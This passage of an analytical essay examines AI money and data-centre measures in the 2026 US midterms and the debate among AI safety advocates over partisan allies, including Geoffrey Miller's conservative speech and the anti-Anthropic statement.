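People who disagree about who should pay whom can all endorse the declaration's principle that "The benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly." Sanders would share the gains through his public wealth fund and Beck through a negative income tax, while the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, wants workers to bargain for their share. Its technology institute supported only the "spirit" of the declaration's principles and published a supplement asking for stronger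 labour rights and more collective bargaining, neither of which is in the shared text.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

Elections gave the two sides another way to influence Congress. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026, with $27.9 million coming from the tech right and $44.4 million from groups that favour AI safety or left-wing populism. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. On Gage's figures, supporters of stronger rules outspent their opponents. These supporters had industry backing too, as their donors included Amodei and other Anthropic staff.

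Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on them. About $21.3 million of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million in his favour. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and made some of the same promises.

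The industry became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The table shows each camp's record in the main November races that Gage lists.

| Camp | Main donors | Main races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right (Leading the Future) | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All three lost |
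| AI safety (Public First) | Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Backed four Democrats and five Republicans | All four Democrats and one Republican won |
| Left-wing populists (Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance) | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates won many races, but mostly in safe seats. In Florida's 25th district, its candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First supported. That was the network's only win that could be classed as competitive.

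The populists' advertised record of "11 for 11" counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Win rates can also mislead because a donor can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

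### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres across ten states, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Nearly half were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to a report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large companies seeking tax breaks.

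These results crossed party lines more than most of the election did. A result of 40 to 1 that includes towns in Ohio and Florida is hard to explain by Democratic enthusiasm alone. MPR News (2026) reported that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres, and that Republicans and Democrats largely made the same argument, complaining about tax breaks and electricity bills.

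The measures on data centres may not represent the whole country. A town is more likely to vote on data centres if somebody has proposed one there and residents have organised against it. Towns where residents welcomed a data centre, or where nobody had proposed one, had little reason to hold a vote.

Voters' reasons also had little to do with AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) identifies electricity costs, land use and local control as the main concerns. The measures could still slow AI development if enough places adopt them, and they may do more to slow it than the October statement. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

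### Why the Democratic wave makes the results hard to credit to AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported the morning after the election that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats had changed hands. The House figure later passed 40. Democrats also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. In a year like that, a group that picked its targets at random from a list of vulnerable Republicans would have looked very successful.

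Public First's results show how much party mattered. The network supported Democrats and Republicans who had promised to take AI risk seriously, and their parties alone would have predicted eight of the nine results. Another example is Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, who said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". A pro-AI group still spent about $1 million to help him, and he lost.

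Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is the only one of the populists' targets whose defeat a Democratic wave can't explain. But one race isn't enough evidence that the advertising defeated him, because challengers beat incumbents for many local reasons.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to connect the results to AI policy by scoring members of Congress from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a booster. It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time, or 87%, were boosters. That sounds damning, but the figure means little without the share of boosters among similar Republicans who kept their seats. If 87% of them were boosters too, supporting AI made no difference. (In the Senate, Newsweek counted two boosters among five defeated Republicans and called that 60%. It is 40%, unless one includes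 Graham, whom it counted for her donations.)

A better test would compare Republicans in equally competitive districts who took different positions on AI, and check whether the boosters did worse than polls or past results predicted. It would also have to account for campaign spending. Husted was an AI booster and a target of two anti-AI groups, but White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Brown won anyway, so crediting his victory to AI would require separating its effect from the national swing and from a backlash against the cryptocurrency industry.

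Surveys give conflicting answers about how much AI influenced votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites from Politico, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, only 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

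Both figures could be accurate, because a voter can call several things major factors but name only one as the most important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs likewise ranked well ahead of AI. The 56% figure also doesn't show which position on AI those voters favored, and some may have supported a candidate because they wanted more AI investment.

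The categories also overlap in voters' minds. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill could describe her concern as AI or as the cost of living. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it, but were not angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI". Hashim, who wants strong AI legislation, also concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

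### What the new Congress can do

The election may change AI law even if AI had no effect on the result. Hashim predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and would preempt state law more narrowly. That would give the signatories of the May letter most of what they asked for, although their party no longer controls Congress.

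Democrats would still need Republican votes. Hashim estimated, while votes were still being counted, that Democrats could hold 56 seats in the Senate and up to 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House if every member voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill instead, after seeing his party lose so badly.

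Newsweek's scores give some reason to think Democrats could find Republican allies. The two parties' average positions in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A bill about testing models might attract Republicans who would not support a moratorium on data-centre construction.

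The danger for cross-party alliances is that AI becomes the Democrats' issue. Mills and Curi report that among 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates for 2028, mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. Republicans still faced pressure from both voters who worry about AI and a president who promotes it. Democrats have an incentive to keep that division visible by forcing Republicans to vote against popular rules, but they need some of those same Republicans' votes to pass the rules.

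## The dispute among safety advocates over partisan allies

Because a new AI law will need votes from both parties, AI safety advocates want support from both, but they disagree about how to win it. Some want to keep the subject out of party politics, and others would speak publicly only about AI. A third group tailors its arguments to each side, and a fourth welcomes any partisan champion with a large audience. Most of this argument has taken place on forums used by rationalists and effective altruists, and it relies more on historical analogies than on data.

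### Keeping parties out

People who want neutrality fear that if one party came to see AI safety as the other side's cause, it could block new rules or repeal old ones whenever it held power. They cite gun control as a warning. In their account, American officials treated guns mainly as a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when activists at the National Rifle Association's convention in Cincinnati shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to campaigning for the right to bear arms. Guns then became part of people's political identity, and state laws moved towards opposite extremes.

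Even so, voters in both parties widely support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Polarization would therefore do limited damage if a few modest rules were enough to make AI safe, but far more if safety required something drastic, such as a worldwide halt.

Advocates of neutrality hope to copy the response to ozone depletion. Scientists had clear evidence of damage, industry helped work out a solution, and the issue never divided the parties much. These advocates would describe AI risk as a technical problem, give conservative and liberal reporters the same early access to findings, and have companies report incidents confidentially, as pilots do. They would also keep some distance from AI ethics critics without attacking them, because many conservatives consider the critics' work on bias left-wing.

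One weakness of the ozone comparison is that chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, while a company that had to stop building superintelligence would have nothing equivalent to sell.

Some advocates would go further and try to reduce public attention, so that legislators could pass useful bills before the parties took sides. But industry lobbyists also benefit from quiet, as the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws showed. The opportunity has largely gone anyway, now that the president has called the danger a hoax and Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. An advocacy group can stay neutral, but that won't keep the issue from becoming partisan.

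### Speaking only about AI

People who hold the single-issue position accept that licences, treaties and limits on computing power are political. They object to safety advocates voicing opinions on everything else. Suppose an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress, raises money to deflect it, and spends her evenings posting about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. Her posts will also annoy some people who would have helped her deflect it.

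Supporters of this position see climate change as a warning. They argue that appeals to polar bears and future generations were nonpartisan, but industries that stood to lose money presented climate policy as a left-wing cause, and activists made that easier by joining other left-wing campaigns. One respondent objected that this history is too simple, because prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly on climate action.

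A more serious objection is that people disagree about what counts as an AI issue. Some people in the field think the likeliest catastrophe begins with a dictator or a few companies using obedient AI to seize power. For them, concentrated wealth is an AI safety issue, and a rule against discussing it would leave out much of the danger. They also regret that the movement kept its distance from the left. They argue that more suspicion of the profit motive might have kept many safety-minded people from joining the companies now racing to build AI.

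Their opponents answer that much of the left doesn't believe AI is powerful. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes a theory from Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball suggests that some left-wing critics need to see the technology industry as shallow and thieving, and that admitting AI could change the world would contradict that view. Ball is guessing at opponents' motives, and Sanders is a prominent exception. But the difference in beliefs matters in practice, because someone who thinks AI is a scam may support a pause on data centres yet see no point in testing models for loss of control.

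Sticking to AI doesn't guarantee neutrality either. An advocate can talk about nothing else for a whole speech and still attack half the country.

### A speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, gave such a speech at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff from the Trump administration. Miller (2025) writes in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* that most AI safety advocates lean left and had neglected potential allies in the Republican Party, which then controlled the White House and Congress.

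Miller had found that many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because it sounded speculative or distant. He therefore covered it quickly and spent most of the speech on what he said superintelligence would ruin even if everybody survived: education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would multiply inside data centres and never assimilate. He said permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on welfare, and AI companions would replace husbands and wives. In his account, developers who had no religion were building themselves a "sand-god", a reference to the sand used to make silicon chips.

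Miller included the technical claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, which Glenn Beck left out of his article about the Stargate data centres. Miller also used this claim to respond to the argument about China, saying that an arms race makes sense only if the winner can use the weapon. If neither country could control superintelligence, Miller argued, both were racing towards the same disaster. Miller asked for strict regulation and treaties, and for a campaign to stigmatise AI developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

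By Miller's account, the talk went well. The audience asked good questions, and conservative media followed up, including Joe Allen of *War Room*. That suggests interest, but it doesn't show that the talk changed minds, and this audience needed little persuading to distrust Silicon Valley. Steve Bannon won loud applause at the same conference for saying that Silicon Valley's engineers shouldn't make decisions for the American people.

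Kaj Sotala, who had expected to like the speech, wrote the sharpest reply. He supported appealing to conservatives in their own terms but thought much of the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists" among the groups putting their faith in a machine god. A listener who believed that would have reason to ignore many of the people who have studied AI risk longest. Miller answered that regulation and treaties weren't enough, that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have", and that safety work often just helps companies look responsible. This is a reasonable defence of stigmatising the companies, but it doesn't explain why the stigma should also cover rationalists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop.

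Another reader challenged the speech's claim that people who know more about AI generally think extinction more likely. Thousands of developers know the technology very well and still build it, and people who are already worried may simply read more about the risks. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI *risks*, which doesn't address the second objection. The correction appeared on a forum, where few people who had heard the speech in Washington were likely to see it.

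Others doubted that conservatives would remain allies. Some complaints at the conference were about chatbots with liberal values, and a company could satisfy those by selling a conservative chatbot that was no safer. Nationalists who distrust international bodies might also support an American ban but oppose the treaty needed to extend it to other countries. Above all, critics said, the movement follows Trump, so its concern about AI could vanish if he told his supporters not to worry.

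Trump told his base to relax about AI in September 2026. Bannon called for action against AI the next day, and Allen signed a statement against Anthropic two months later. Most Republican voters still put safety ahead of innovation in a poll taken just after Trump's posts, but their opinion of AI had improved by October. The critics seem to have been wrong that activists would follow Trump, and it is too early to say whether they were wrong about the voters.

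Defenders of the alliance compare it to America's partnership with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which didn't require the two countries to like each other. By the same comparison, the allies could quarrel once their common enemy is gone.

### Whether popularity protects an issue

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) rejects the fear behind the other strategies, that partisan champions will make the right more hostile to AI safety. Lovely agrees that such hostility would be bad, but argues that champions don't cause it once an issue is prominent and popular, because adopting a popular issue improves a politician's image without damaging the issue's.

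Lovely offers four examples but no polling or other evidence for them, and each has at least one rival explanation.

| Example | Lovely's interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's tariffs | Trump backed down because partisan attacks on an unpopular policy hurt him | He paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after investors sold government bonds |
| The immigration operation in Minneapolis | Trump backed down for the same reason | Federal agents shot dead two American citizens there in January 2026, and some Republicans objected too |
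| Joe Biden's border policy | Republican attacks didn't make Biden want a looser border | Democratic mayors were also complaining about the number of arrivals |
| Flock's surveillance cameras | Right-wing users endorsed Sanders's opposition to them while insulting him | People whom Sanders put off may not have posted |

The two examples about Trump also don't fit AI well. In both, he abandoned something he had started, whereas a pause on advanced AI would require him to impose a restriction he has mocked. The examples also include only occasions when he gave way. He signed his tax and spending bill in July 2025 even though it polled badly and Democrats had attacked it for weeks.

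Of the two claims in Lovely's principle, the first has better evidence. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, points out that Gina Hinojosa unseated Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so her victory can't show that the moratorium gained her votes, but it evidently didn't stop her from winning. Her victory provides no evidence about the second claim, that Republicans don't think less of a policy when a Democrat champions it. The only direct evidence on that is the Flock example, which consists of social media posts.

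Background checks on gun buyers fit Lovely's argument less well. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, around nine in ten Americans supported wider checks, and President Obama championed them. In April 2013 a bill to expand them failed in the Senate with 54 votes, six short of the number it needed, because most Republicans opposed it. The policy stayed popular with voters of both parties, as Lovely would predict, but legislators also answer to primary voters, donors and organised groups.

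The condition that AI be prominent is also doubtful. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote in an open-ended New York Times and Siena poll. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in an exit poll, more people called corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran crucial or major factors in their vote than said the same of AI and data centres. Politicians can more easily ignore a popular measure if few people base their vote on it.

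Polls could show that Lovely is wrong. If a pollster asked the same question about mandatory testing before and after a prominent Democrat took up the issue, and support fell among Republicans but held steady among independents, the Democrat's involvement would probably have hurt the issue. Several Republican legislators dropping bills they had once sponsored would also be evidence against Lovely's view. Neither has clearly happened yet, since the Republican shift in October was in feelings about AI rather than in support for regulating it.

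Lovely's best argument doesn't depend on the examples. Trump may be the one person who could order a pause, but he will be reluctant to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market, and partisans have many of the largest audiences that could pressure him. Lovely therefore supports funding both right-wing and left-wing groups. He expects few of them to refuse money from a donor who also funds the other side, since corporations routinely fund both parties. The exception is a donor famous for being partisan, such as George Soros. Effective altruists may be acquiring that reputation on the right, where the White House has presented their movement as a rival to Americanism.

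### What fringe shows cost, and whom they reach

A senator who adopts a warning about AI has a reputation to protect and may have to defend the warning in a hearing, while a conspiracy host has fewer constraints. A researcher who goes on such a show controls only the answers, and the host can follow them with a claim about depopulation or demons. Declining the invitation doesn't fully protect a researcher, because outlets can use published opinions in the same way. Natural News used Roman Yampolskiy's published estimate of the danger to introduce an "extermination agenda".

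Listeners may also blame the wrong people. A person who concludes that globalists are building AI to kill off the population will watch for globalists, and may trust a reckless company whose owner denounces them. Miller's speech creates a milder version of this risk because it describes AI developers as liberal atheists from the Bay Area, when a Christian company in Texas could lose control of its systems just as easily.

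Advocates rarely find out when an association has damaged their standing. One forum user described a person of great cultural influence who lost interest in the rationalists after hearing, wrongly, that they were connected with the alt-right. The story is secondhand but plausible, since officials and scientists who stop reading someone's papers seldom tell the author. But avoiding fringe shows doesn't guarantee a good reputation. The accounts Johnston studied were already accusing safety groups of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas.

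Anger is another risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition that turns public anger at AI executives into political action, because few people will march for hedged demands such as a pause that begins only if every company agrees. But it acknowledges that some people online admire young men who attack chief executives. Telling such an audience that developers are traitors could lead to violence, which would discredit the movement with nearly everyone else.

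The argument for appearing on partisan programmes anyway is that some people have no other source on AI they trust, and the climate experiments suggest that a speaker from a person's own side can persuade them when a scientist can't. If the host will discuss AI regardless, declining the invitation only removes the expert from the programme. Glenn Beck's audience, for example, got its most accurate information when a specialist was speaking.

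That reasoning works best for a long live interview, where the guest can correct the host. It works badly for a short recorded clip, or for a show that would otherwise have ignored AI, since the guest's appearance may then create bad coverage as well as good. It is also weaker for the most extreme outlets, because a partisan show such as Beck's can reach many of the same conservatives with fewer drawbacks.

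### Allies against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by people from almost every camp. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter.

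The signatories include Miller and Allen, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, who helped coin the label TESCREAL. Two months earlier, *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) had attributed the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation to an apparently coordinated effort by the people that label describes. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

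The signatories disagree even about the charge of self-serving regulation, which covers both the objection that Anthropic wants too little regulation and the objection that it wants too much. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon fears the company will use safety requirements to shut out competitors.

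The statement is a call to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but it proposes no law, test or penalty. Dellinger considers it so vague that almost anyone could sign. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who had analysed the reaction to Coxon, found it "too strong" to sign, though he agrees that Anthropic seeks power. Hendrycks says that many safety groups agreed in private but feared losing funding or their relationship with the company. If so, the list of names understates support among safety groups, though outsiders cannot check how many agreed.

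Safety advocates were already divided over Anthropic. Some want every developer to stop, while others would rather have the most responsible company in the lead. In the second group's view, an attack on Anthropic alone could help a worse competitor.

The alliance also had some of the drawbacks of associating with fringe figures. Dellinger notes that Verdon had blamed Anthropic, without public evidence, for Jensen Huang's removal from Nvidia. Researchers who signed the complaint about Anthropic didn't endorse that claim, but their names now appear beside his.

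The statement succeeded as publicity but had no visible effect on the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever. The signatories would find it harder to stay in agreement if Congress took up their complaint. A bill requiring government approval for self-improving AI would give Soares part of what he wants, but Verdon would see it as the regulatory capture he signed the statement to oppose.
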